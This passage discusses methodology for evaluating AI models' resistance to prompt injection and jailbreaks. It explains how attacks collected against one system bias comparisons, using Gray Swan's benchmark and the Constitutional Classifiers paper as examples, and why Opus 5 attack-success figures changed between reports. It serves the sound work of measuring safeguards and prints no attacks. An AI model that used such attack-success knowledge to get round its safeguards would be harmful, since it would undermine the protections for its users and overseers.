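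However, people develop adaptive attacks against a particular system, so replaying them against any other system is a static test. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark consists of attacks from its public competitions, and models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse on it than other models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets. The same bias favours the middle system in the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, because it was tested on attacks that people had developed against the prototype. A paper that compares a new classifier with an old one on attacks collected from the old one will tend to find an improvement even if there is none.

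Static results also go out of date. In July, The Decoder reported from Anthropic's figures that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, the reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests began to include the handover to older models. Both figures are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing the date, the version of the attack set and which safeguards were switched on.
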